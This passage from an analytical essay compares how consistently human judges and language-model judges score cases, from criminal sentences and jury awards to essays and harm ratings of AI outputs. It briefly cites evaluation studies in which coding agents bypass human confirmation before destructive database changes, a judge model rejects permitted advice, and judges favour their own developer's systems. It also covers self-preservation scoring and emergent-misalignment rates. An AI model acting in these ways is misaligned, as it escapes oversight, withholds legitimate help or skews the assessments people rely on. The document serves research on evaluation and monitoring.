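The average prison term was seven years. The judges' own averages had a standard deviation of about 2.7 years, calculated from the published sums of squares. These differences between judges' averages are the level part, which makes up 21 percent of the variance. The last column combines the pattern and occasion parts, which make up 34 percent. The researchers attributed 22.8 points of that 34 percent to judges reacting differently to individual facts. The type of offence accounted for 11.7 of those points, because judges disagreed about how much worse a bank robbery is than a fraud. The offender's record accounted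 for 4.8, the money involved for 2.3, age and role in the crime for 1.5 each, and whether there was a plea or a trial for 1.0.

Some of these figures could be due to chance, and the design allows a rough check. Each judge's 16 sentences allow 15 independent comparisons. Six of these measure the effects of single facts, and the other nine together account for the remaining 11 points. If those 11 points were entirely due to chance, chance would also contribute about 1.2 points to each of the six single-fact figures. The disagreement over robbery and fraud is far larger than that, but the figures for age, role and plea are not clearly above it. Stable pattern differences therefore make up somewhere between 15 and 34 percent of the variance in prison terms, compared with about 20 percent for level.

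Harshness mattered more here than in the Second Circuit. One reason may be that these judges came from the whole country, and southern judges gave substantially longer sentences. The measures also differ. Ranks give every case equal weight, while the variance of prison terms depends mostly on the longest terms.

The judges also disagreed about the purpose of their sentences. After passing sentence, each judge named a main goal for four of the cases, and a majority named the same goal in only three of the 16 cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender away from the public often gave the longest terms, and those who hoped for rehabilitation often gave the shortest. Clancy and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might choose a sentence first and then a goal to fit it.

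### Agreement about the wrong and disagreement about the amount

Two judges can agree on how serious a case is and still give different sentences, because one thinks three years in prison is severe and the other thinks it is mild. To look for this, Clancy and colleagues asked judges to rate the severity of nine combinations of prison, supervision and fine, then used each judge's ratings to build a scale and re-score that judge's sentences. Differences in how severe the judges found the punishments accounted for 39 percent of the variance in the new scores, and the cases for only 14 percent. The 39 percent is hard to interpret because some judges found it difficult to rate a punishment without knowing the crime, and a judge who habitually uses the top of a rating scale would seem to impose severe sentences whatever he thought of prison.

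Experiments on punitive damages separate the two steps more clearly. In an American civil case, a jury can order a defendant who behaved outrageously to pay punitive damages on top of compensation. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, gave personal injury cases to people eligible for jury service. They largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how severely to punish it, but their dollar awards were much more erratic. A companion article by Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, *Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law*, adds that ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 were similar across race, age, education, wealth and gender. Exxon funded the experiments, and large companies have an interest in evidence that juries set damages erratically.

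Real juries show the same kind of inconsistency. *Punitive Damages* (2002), a book by Sunstein, Hastie and three co-authors, describes two identical lawsuits against BMW in Alabama, in the same court and before the same judge. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none.

The explanation that Kahneman and colleagues give is that dollars form a scale with no upper limit. A scale from 0 to 6 has a labelled top and bottom, so people know roughly what a 5 means. Nothing tells a juror how many dollars correspond to "very outrageous". Each juror has to pick a conversion rate, and the rates can differ enormously. Suppose three jurors all rate one case 2 and another case 4:

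| Juror | Dollars per point | Case rated 2 | Case rated 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| B | 500,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| C | 5 million | 10 million | 20 million |

In this invented example, the jurors agree that the second case deserves twice the punishment of the first, yet their awards for either case differ by a factor of 100. The amount a defendant pays therefore depends far more on the juror than on what the defendant did. Averaging is of limited help because the largest award dominates the mean, which is $3.7 million in the first case even though two of the three jurors chose $1 million or less. Telling all the jurors that a particular reference case was worth $1 million would remove the disagreement, since each could work out the other awards by proportion.

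The 0 to 6 scale itself produces some of the agreement, because no two people can differ by more than six points, and two jurors who both answer 5 may have different levels of outrage in mind. But converting outrage to dollars clearly adds disagreement. The severity of the plaintiff's injury and the size of the company also strongly affected the awards, so people considered more than their outrage when they named a sum.

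The 2002 book reports experiments with more than 600 mock juries. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of it, lists among the book's main findings that awards were larger and more variable when people deliberated and decided as juries.

Prison terms fall between the two kinds of scale. A statutory maximum limits disagreement, but it is often high, as with the 20 years for the bank robbery in the 1974 experiment. The fines in that experiment varied more like damages. In the extortion case they ranged from nothing to $158,000, and the judge who set the highest fine gave a prison term of five years, half the median term.

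### Models given the same cases as judges

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* is the nearest equivalent of the 1974 experiment for language models. It compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, using three styles of prompt. The first only asked for a sentence, the second included worked examples, and the third asked the model to reason step by step. All the models deviated less from the judges' average than the judges did, and the researchers concluded that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than human judges.

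The researchers argued that the judges' average is a minimal standard, and that models that do better than the judges by this standard must be "closer to any plausible ground truth". This would be true of a model that always gave exactly the average sentence, whatever the correct sentence is, because the model would have the same bias as the judges and no variance.

The argument can fail for a model that is merely near the average. Suppose that the judges' sentences for one case average 8 years with a standard deviation of 3, and that a model always answers 10. If the judges' sentences follow a bell curve, they lie about 2.4 years from their average on average. The model is only 2 years away, so it passes the test. Its actual accuracy depends on the correct sentence:

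| Correct sentence | Judges' mean squared error | Model's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 10 | 1 |
| 8 years | 9 | 4 |
| 6 years | 13 | 16 |

If the correct sentence is below 6.75 years, the judges are more accurate than the model, even though the model is closer to their average. A correct sentence of 6 years is quite plausible when the judges' sentences vary this much. Distance from the average cannot show whether the model errs in the same direction as the judges but by more, which is what matters here.

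Almost anything that combines many opinions would also pass the test. The average sentence from nine judges drawn at random from this group would typically vary by 1 year instead of 3, because the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of judges. Language models learn from the writing of many people, so their answers are, unsurprisingly, less idiosyncratic than one judge's. Comparing the models with small panels of judges would be a more demanding test, and would show whether the models offer anything beyond the benefit of averaging.

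The average may also contain an error that all the judges share, such as punishing rape too lightly, and a model that matches the average will repeat that error in every case. With only two cases, running a model hundreds of times shows precisely how far it is from the judges on those two, but little about how far it would be on a fraud or a burglary. Worked examples in a prompt further complicate the comparison if they include criminal sentences, because they show the model roughly what level of punishment is usual, while the judges had to rely on memory.

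Real court sentences cover a wider range of cases. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study by Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph, compared models' sentences with those that courts had imposed. The models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and were about as severe. Answers were consistent across repeated runs of one model and across different models. The models are old, since the researchers posted their data file, *AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv*, in October 2024.

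A strong correlation is easier to achieve when the cases range from minor to very grave, because any sensible judge will put most of them in the right order. Correlations also ignore whether one set of sentences is harsher overall, so the finding about severity is more informative. But each real case has only one human sentence, so the pilot study can't show how much human judges would have disagreed about these cases, or whether the model or the court was wrong when they differed.

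Consistency within a model also doesn't guarantee that different models agree. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised on whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. Both were almost perfectly consistent, so someone who asked only one of them would have no reason to suspect a disagreement. The close agreement between models in the pilot study suggests that they may disagree less about sentencing than about contracts.

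### Precedent, sympathy and small wrongs

Judges and models can also differ in which facts influence their decisions. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 U.S. federal judges a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment used a 2 × 2 design in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and a weak precedent favoured one side or the other. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal points but did not mention the defendant's character.

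*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) repeated the experiment with 91 students from elite U.S. law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent, and sympathy made no clear difference. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. They tried several ways of prompting it to decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

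GPT-4o did better than the judges if we count only scatter and sensitivity to irrelevant facts. Posner and Saran disagree. In a passage that the bankruptcy judge Norton (2025) quotes, they argue that human judges' ability to depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result seems like a weakness but is a strength. They also take the model's resemblance to students as a sign that it did worse than the judges, since few people think students are better at judging than professionals. Here they assume that the judges' experience improved their decision in this case, which the experiment does not test. A reader who thinks the law should have decided the appeal could draw the opposite conclusion.

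The human results are also uncertain, because 31 judges spread over four versions leaves only about eight per version. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law mattered. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) report no precedent effects among 299 judges from seven countries who decided a criminal appeal and set a prison sentence. The contrast between judges and models is therefore better supported for precedent than for sympathy.

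In University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner says that AI models also followed the rules in another experiment, on a dispute over which state's law applied, while human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes.

Following a rule strictly can also mean punishing small and large wrongs alike. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which one player divides 30 points between himself and another. An observer with 10 points can then reduce the first player's earnings to zero, at a cost of 0 to 9 points. The researchers compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 "agents", which were copies of four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) with different personas in their prompts.

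People punished more often when the split was more unequal and less often when punishment cost more. The models punished much more often at a 16:14 split than at an equal 15:15 split, but their rate of punishment then stayed about the same up to 20:10. Taking one extra point therefore carried nearly the same risk of losing everything as taking five. Cost generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more often when punishment cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to cost more like people did.

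A crossed study of these models' judgments might find very little disparity, because nearly every agent punishes nearly every unfair split. But cases that differ in severity receive the same penalty, and a measure of scatter between judges doesn't detect that. It would appear only as a small case effect, meaning that penalties barely change as the wrong gets worse. The game exaggerates the problem somewhat, since the observer could only take everything or nothing. A model that could choose the size of the penalty might have increased it with the size of the wrong.

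In most versions of the task, participants rated their feelings about the split before deciding whether to punish. When Liu and colleagues removed this step, both people and models punished less often, and the drop was larger for three of the four models than for people. Asking questions before a decision can therefore change the penalty even when the facts stay the same. All four models are now well behind the best available, so the numbers may not carry over to current models.

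### What invented cases leave out

The most obvious objection to all these experiments is that the sentences are never carried out. Judges may think less carefully about a hypothetical defendant, and a judge who is inclined to be tough, or to take a chance on probation, can do so without hurting anyone. Partridge and Eldridge took this objection seriously, partly because some judges in their experiment passed sentences that the law did not allow. They classified 37 of the 972 responses to the first twenty cases as ambiguous or unlawful.

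They reasoned that carelessness should matter least when judges have long experience of similar cases, so they looked separately at the longest-serving judges and the eight familiar offences. The disagreement there was almost as wide, and they concluded that any exaggeration from carelessness was probably small. The check is indirect, because experienced judges may also hurry through an exercise, but it makes it unlikely that unfamiliar cases caused most of the disagreement.

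A paper file also leaves out the defendant's manner in court. Partridge and Eldridge thought seeing the defendant would change individual sentences more than the range of sentences among judges, since a defendant who makes a good impression may well get a lower sentence from all of them. Giving every judge the same presentence report probably reduced disagreement, because in practice two probation officers can describe similar offenders quite differently.

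The cards in the 1979 survey held much less information than a presentence report, and the judges might have disagreed less if they had known more. Clancy and colleagues reply that, according to earlier research, people who decide sentences and parole rely on no more than about five facts or groups of facts. They also compared their results with an analysis of real sentences. For bank robbery, the offender's record, age, role and plea had the same order of influence in both. For fraud, the record came first in both, but age fell from second place in the survey to last in the real sentences. This suggests that, on average, the judges weighted the facts roughly as they would in real cases, but it cannot show that they disagreed as much in court as they did in the interviews.

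A paper case is closer to a language model's actual task than to a judge's, because in real use a model also reads text and bears no consequences. If judges answer carelessly when nothing depends on their answers, their sentences will be more scattered, while the models' sentences will probably be affected little or not at all. The gap between the 123 retired judges and the models could then be wider than it would be in a courtroom, and the experiment can't measure how much wider.

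The choice of cases also limits the conclusions. Partridge and Eldridge warn that the range of 5 to 18 years in their bank robbery file shows how judges reacted to one robber, not how they sentence bank robbery in general. Their twenty cases were not a random sample, so the fact that judges disagreed about prison in 16 of them does not mean they would disagree in 80 percent of real cases. Court records cover real defendants and real consequences, but no two of those defendants are identical.

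## Panels of language models scoring the same material

Crossed experiments are much cheaper to run with language models than with human judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark the same student essays. The project made more than 110,000 model calls and cost about $460. The study did not test judgments of harm, but every model marked every essay more than once, so the results separate level, pattern and occasion differences, which most studies of harm ratings can't do.

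The main collection was 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked from 0 to 1,000. Twelve models each marked every essay three times: Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon's Nova Lite, Nova 2 Lite and Nova Pro, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, and Qwen3-32B. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select striking results afterwards.

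| Source of variation | Variance | Share of all variance | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 14,552 | 60% | |
| Level (a judge's overall harshness) | 4,048 | 17% | 42% |
| Pattern (a judge's view of particular essays or topics) | 3,716 | 15% | 39% |
| Occasion (the same judge on another run) | 1,877 | 8% | 19% |

The corresponding standard deviations are about 64 points for level, 61 for pattern and 43 for occasion. The split is similar to that in the 1979 survey of federal judges, where differences in overall harshness made up 38 percent of the disagreement about prison terms. The similarity may be a coincidence, since both figures depend on which judges and cases the researchers chose.

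Llama 3.3 was the most lenient of the 12 models, with an average mark 30 points above the human average, and Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, at 189 points below. The usual agreement figures do not show this 219-point gap, because all 12 models' correlations with the human marks were between 0.47 and 0.56. Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick both had a correlation of 0.53, yet Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays about 149 points lower. The choice between these two models could therefore determine whether a student who needed 600 points passed, even though their correlations are the same.

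Trained human markers differ much less in harshness than the models do. Sunkavalli also used 1,400 English essays that two trained people had each marked. Their average marks differed by about 1 percent of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15 to 33 percent. The gap between the extremes of 11 models will naturally be wider than the gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The standard deviation for the models was still 8 to 15 times larger. This may be partly because human markers train together on sample essays, whereas each model received only the written instructions.

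### Harshness depends on the material

Models' relative harshness changed between the Portuguese and English essays, so developers cannot rely on measuring a model's harshness once and then subtracting it. In English, Sonnet 4.6 was only the sixth harshest of 11 judges, and Llama 3.3, the one lenient judge in Portuguese, was slightly harsher than Sonnet 4.6. The two collections differ in language, topic, marking scale and human markers, so it is unclear which caused the change. Even on the same Portuguese essays, asking for one overall mark instead of five partial marks moved some judges' harshness by more than half of the standard deviation of the human marks.

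Zhu and colleagues found similar reversals with five models that judged their own and one another's answers: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions, but one of the harshest on MindEval, a set of 50 simulated mental health conversations. Differences in overall harshness, the level part of the variance, made up a little over a third of the judges' disagreement on MT-Bench (an average of 0.53, against 0.93 for the rest) and about two-thirds on MindEval. Each judge scored each answer once, so the remaining disagreement combines pattern and occasion differences.

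In that study, the level part also includes favouritism, because the researchers calculated it separately for each system under test. Qwen was the weakest of the five on MT-Bench by the panel's average, but tied for first when it was the judge.

Zhu and colleagues report that judge differences accounted for more than 94 percent of the variance in a system's average score over the whole of MT-Bench, not in its single scores. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variance between questions was 0.63 and the residual variance was 0.56. Averaging over 80 questions divides both by 80, which leaves less than 0.01 of each. The variance due to the choice of judge stays at 0.34, because one judge's harshness affects all 80 scores in the same way. A larger benchmark would therefore raise the percentage even if the judges disagreed no more than before.

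Essay marks and harm ratings are hard to compare because low marks are harsh, while low harm ratings are lenient. Sonnet 4.6 gave the lowest marks to the Portuguese essays, and in Apollo Research's test of coding-agent logs the Claude models, including Sonnet 4.6, tended to give low harm ratings. Sonnet 4.6 may be strict about essays and lenient about coding agents, or it may just tend to choose low numbers. Reversing the harm scale, so that 10 meant harmless, would help distinguish these explanations.

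The method carries over to harm ratings, because it would work on any collection of logs or conversations that several models have scored repeatedly. The sizes of the differences are much less likely to carry over. Developers train their models extensively on what counts as harmful and follow different policies, so models may disagree more about harm than about prose. Essay marks also spread across the middle of the scale, while a monitor of real systems would mostly see harmless cases and a few grave ones. Even in Apollo's collection, where researchers planted a failure in every log, only 45 of the 2,904 logs had a reference score of 10. Sunkavalli's judges also had to answer briefly, whereas Apollo's had to give detailed reasons, and this difference might affect the scores.

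### Which harms models disagree about

Models agree better about some kinds of harm than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* compares six judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Command A. They assessed answers to 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, and to 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields such as finance. Each judge had to say whether the answer was safe. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance:

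| English answers | Raw agreement on safety | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and similar subjects | 92% | 0.60 |
| Regulated advice and decisions | 74% | −0.04 |

Haiku 4.5 caused much of the disagreement about regulated advice. It rated most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the other judges passed most of them. If five judges passed every answer and a sixth rejected four in five, raw agreement would be 73 percent, almost the same as this panel's, and alpha would be below zero.

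Haiku 4.5 was harsher than the other judges on advice but close to them on violence. This looks like a level difference within the advice category, but it is a pattern difference across both categories, so subtracting a constant from Haiku 4.5's harm ratings would make it too lenient about violence. Chance is not a good explanation, because when the researchers translated the same answers into five other languages, Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts on the advice matched across languages about 80 percent of the time. Its written reason is also a recognisable policy that some regulators might share.

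The six models may have agreed more on violence partly because it is easy to judge a refusal safe. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers, and when asked about violence it mostly refused or gave a standard disclaimer. The experiment therefore shows less about how the models would rate a detailed answer to a dangerous question. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the judges, and it passed every piece of its own advice in all six languages.

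*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used stronger models to grade harm on a scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored 11 systems' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts. The researchers compared each pair of judges' rankings of the answers using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs of answers that two judges put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

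Claude and Gemini agreed most about prejudice towards social groups, with an average tau of 0.70. Gemini and GPT-5.1 agreed least about unreliable factual claims, with 0.46. Without ties, the judges would put 15 percent of pairs of answers in opposite orders in the first case and 27 percent in the second. Tau isn't affected by differences in harshness, so this disagreement combines pattern and occasion differences.

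Abhishek and colleagues ranked the 11 systems by the average harm in their worst 5 percent of answers, and this ranking was much more stable. Removing GPT-5.1 from the panel left the order unchanged, and removing either of the other judges gave a tau of 0.89 with the original order, equivalent to reversing three of the 55 pairs. A panel can thus rank systems consistently even if its members often disagree about which of two answers is worse. This is reassuring for benchmarks, but not for penalties based on a single answer. Abhishek and colleagues did not compare the judges with people, so errors that all three judges share could affect the ranking too.

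Apollo's logs also varied in how hard they were to score. Nearly every judge came closest to the reference scores on unwanted deletions, and most did worst on failures to follow instructions. A single judge's average error differed by up to 0.9 points between types of failure. The judges' explanations, as Apollo reads them, suggest that they applied different policies. Claude models often recognised a violation but discounted it if the work was internal or the agent had only planned the action. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to excuse anything that nobody had explicitly prohibited, including when an agent bypassed human confirmation for a destructive database change. GPT-5.4 Nano raised hypothetical worst cases and gave the public website token an 8, higher than any of the seven larger judges did.

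Those seven judges' scores for the token and the unrequested production run reveal little about whether some judges score higher overall or the judges disagree about how the logs compare. The variance within a log averages about 3.5, and differences between the judges' own averages account for two-thirds of it. With only two logs, however, disagreement about how the logs compare also strongly affects those averages. Correcting for this reduces the share due to some judges scoring higher overall to about 35 percent. Neither figure describes the full collection, because Apollo chose the two logs to illustrate disagreement.

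### What changes when the same model answers again

In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, score pairs of answers to 29 tasks on a scale of 1 to 10. Each model scored each answer 50 times. Variation between runs made up 44.7 percent of the total variance, but the typical deviation was only about 0.6 points. The percentage is high because Yagubyan chose good answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so there was little other variance. If the answers had differed in quality with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same run-to-run variation would have made up about 8 percent, close to the figure for the Portuguese essays.

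Each model also chose the better answer in each pair, again 50 times. On average, about 14 percent of a model's choices went against its own majority, and these reversals were concentrated in a few tasks. Each model was completely consistent on about 30 percent of tasks and went against its majority more than a fifth of the time on another 28 percent. A majority vote over 11 runs was enough, on average, to match the 50-run verdict 95 percent of the time. But even after 50 runs, the two models' majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 tasks.

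Much of the variation between runs comes from the temperature setting. Lowering it from 1 to 0 reduced minority choices from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. In the essay experiment, the original temperature of 0.7 accounted for between 38 and 100 percent of the variance between runs, depending on the judge. Setting it to 0 made the judges more consistent but changed no judge's harshness by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

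Models also differ in their consistency. In *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), several judge models each scored every transcript of an AI system's behaviour five times. The Claude models hardly ever changed their scores, and Sonnet 4 was the most consistent. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially for self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning, and the variation was greater without extended reasoning. The variation also grew with the average score, which matters because a change of one or two points around Bloom's threshold of 7 can change the published rate.

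Apollo found that larger and newer judges vary less between runs, which suggests that this variation is becoming a smaller problem. The newest judges in its test were Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The same trend is not apparent for harshness. Opus 4.6 was further from the human essay marks than Opus 4.5, and Sonnet 4.6 was further from them than both of its predecessors.

### A new version can be a new judge

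The essay experiment included five pairs of older and newer models. In the table, a positive number means that the newer model gave higher marks to the same essays:

| Change of model | Change in average mark (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

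All five changes were larger than chance could plausibly explain. They had no common direction, even within one family, so a user could not have predicted from the first Sonnet update that the second would make the judge much harsher. If a school had marked one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6, its students' scores would have dropped 133 points even if they wrote just as well. A platform that replaced its judge in the same way could report a sudden rise or fall in harmful content when the content had not changed.

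Agreement with human marks, measured by a weighted kappa, changed along with harshness in four of the five pairs. Sunkavalli had wrongly predicted that an update might change a model's harshness but not its agreement, and so escape notice. However, a user can't tell from a fall in kappa whether the new version is too harsh or too lenient, or by how much.

Scoring a fixed set of essays with both versions shows directly whether the scoring has changed. With 20 essays, this test had at least an 86 percent chance of detecting each of the four larger changes. Detecting the 19-point change between the Opus models required about 100 essays. Users need to have kept the old scores, because a developer or hosting service can withdraw the old model. During Sunkavalli's experiment, the hosting service cut off access to Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English essays, so Sonnet 4 has no English results.

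All 12 judges ran on a single service, Amazon Bedrock, so the experiment can't show whether a change in scores came from the model itself or from how the service ran it. The distinction hardly matters to a user who relies on a hosted judge, since the scores change either way.

### Correcting a judge with human scores

The simplest correction for harshness is to have people score a sample of cases, calculate how far the model's average lies above or below theirs, and subtract the difference from all the model's later scores. Sunkavalli tested this on essays outside the sample. The size of the error is the root mean squared error (the square root of the mean squared error), averaged over the judges:

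| Correction | Typical error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference, 10 essays | 167 |
| Subtract the average difference, 30 essays | 162 |
| Subtract the average difference, 100 essays | 160 |
| Also adjust the spread of marks, 100 essays | 154 |

Ten essays give about three-quarters of the improvement that 100 do. After that the error barely falls, because subtracting a constant cannot remove pattern differences or mistakes in the human marks. The remaining error is large. Sunkavalli's figures imply that the human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average mark would produce an error of about 180. The typical judge did worse than this before correction, and the best correction brought the error only about 15 percent below 180.

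Calibration can also change which judge looks best. Before correction, Sonnet 4.6, the harshest judge, had the largest error, 243 points, and Llama 3.3 had a much smaller one, 183. Subtracting the squared bias from the mean squared error gives the squared error that would remain after a perfect correction. Sonnet 4.6 had a bias of 189 points, so its remaining error would be √(243² − 189²), or about 153 points, the lowest of the 12. Llama 3.3 had a bias of only 30 points, so its remaining error would be √(183² − 30²), or about 181 points, which is the highest of the 12 and no better than giving every essay the same mark.

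At a pass mark of 600, before correction, Nova Lite failed 56 percent of all the essays even though they had passed under the human marks. Correction with 100 essays cut that share to 10 percent, but the share that Nova Lite wrongly passed rose from 1 to 16 percent, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. Sunkavalli concluded that none of the judges was fit to make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

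A single constant is also not enough to correct a judge that is harsher on good work than on bad. The models appeared to overmark the weakest Portuguese essays by 62 points and undermark the strongest by 216. Part of this pattern is an illusion, because an essay with a very high human mark is more likely to have had a generous marker, and a second marker would tend to give it less. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's marks and compared the models' marks with the other person's. The models still compressed the scale on two sets of essays, but not on a third, and they stretched it on the fourth. For harm ratings, similar compression would mean overrating trivial incidents and underrating disasters, so a human-scored sample needs cases from the whole scale.

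Human-scored samples of harm are usually small. On Bloom's 40 hand-labelled transcripts, Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest rank correlation with the human labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. With so few transcripts, the rough 95 percent intervals are wide, at 0.75 to 0.92 for Opus 4.1 and 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet 4.5, so the difference between the two is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues had also refined their instructions while looking at these two models' mistakes, which probably gave both an advantage. Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human labels at the low and high ends of the scale, which is more useful for a tool with a threshold.

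People also disagree about the right answer. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed the second half of the last message in 50 health conversations and tested whether AI systems properly handled the missing information, for example by asking a question instead of giving a confident answer. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged all 200 answers, and two independent clinicians judged 50 of them. Of those 50, the models accepted between 66 and 84 percent, one clinician accepted 52 percent, and the other accepted 70 percent.

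All four judges were clearly more lenient than the first clinician, but the second was within their range. Calibrating the models to one clinician or the other would produce quite different safety rates. Afrasyab, also a physician, added a third set of labels, and a majority vote across the three sets accepted 54 percent. This supports the view that the models were too lenient, though Afrasyab's labels influenced the majority. Automatic deletion had also left some questions answerable, so a confident reply to those was not necessarily a mistake.

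### Averaging across models

Averaging several judges' scores reduces the errors they don't share. In Apollo's test, GPT-5.5 alone missed the reference score by 0.90 points on average. Averaging its scores with those of Opus 4.8 reduced this to 0.85, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced it to 0.82. The best rank correlation rose from 0.90 for one model to 0.91 for two and 0.92 for three. These modest gains are probably overestimates, because Apollo picked the best combinations using the same logs on which it measured them.

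The gains were more useful for cheap models. Apollo found that the average of two cheap judges often beat one run of an expensive judge. It recommends Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 Nano, a pair that costs about 4 cents per log, compared with 42 cents for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.4 Nano is unsuitable as the only judge because it tends to assume the worst, but averaging can offset this if the other judge tends to underrate harm. Letting models reason before answering, which also raises the cost of each score, improved the small models' rank correlations by 0.06 to 0.09. It made almost no difference to the strongest models, perhaps because Apollo already required all of the models to explain their scores in detail.

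At every panel size, the best combination included models from different developers, because models from one family tend to make similar errors. The errors of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.76. Averaging two equally accurate judges with that correlation leaves 88 percent of one judge's error variance, compared with 50 percent if their errors were uncorrelated. Gemini models were an exception, as their errors did not resemble one another as closely.

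Close agreement between models in the same family can easily be mistaken for accuracy. Sonnet 5's and Opus 4.8's rankings of Apollo's logs had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, higher than either had with the reference. If a company used one model to check the other, the results would look excellent, but the check would miss most of the errors they share. The reference scores also came from language models, so even the figures for mixed panels may overstate how well averaging removes errors.

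Scores can also shift when the judge and the system under test come from the same company. Afrasyab found that judges were more favourable to their own company's system, after allowing for each judge's general leniency. Leaving out the judge from each system's own company changed which system seemed safest. The statistical evidence is limited because four judges and four systems can be paired in only 24 ways. The real pairing showed the strongest effect of the 24, which gives a p-value of 0.04, the lowest this test can produce.

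Using a whole panel for every case multiplies the cost. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the cases and their harshness cancels out in the overall average. With five judge calls per question on MT-Bench, a single randomly chosen judge picked a different top system from the full panel 51 percent of the time. Rotation reduced this to 20 percent at the same cost. Giving the single judge ten times as many calls did not help, because its harshness and favouritism stayed the same.

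Rotating judge models across cases works well for comparing systems but not for deciding individual cases. If only one model judges each case, the result depends on which model it is, much as a defendant's sentence depends on which judge hears the case. Rotation balances the average over all cases but leaves the disparity between similar ones. Reducing that disparity requires several models for each case, or at least for those near a threshold.

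### One threshold and three misalignment rates

Researchers often turn scores into a rate by counting the cases beyond a fixed threshold. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* shows how strongly such a rate can depend on the judge. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, here risky financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. A common test has a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Three judges scored the same 400 answers from one such model:

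| Judge | Answers counted as misaligned | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 39 of 396 | 9.85% |
| GPT-OSS | 23 of 400 | 5.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 400 | 0.50% |

The highest rate is almost 20 times the lowest, although the answers and thresholds were the same. The original researchers reported about 21.5 percent for this model, using an earlier version of GPT-4o as the judge. That figure came from a different set of answers, so the choice of judge may explain only part of the gap. A direct comparison is difficult because the service that hosted the earlier version no longer offers it.

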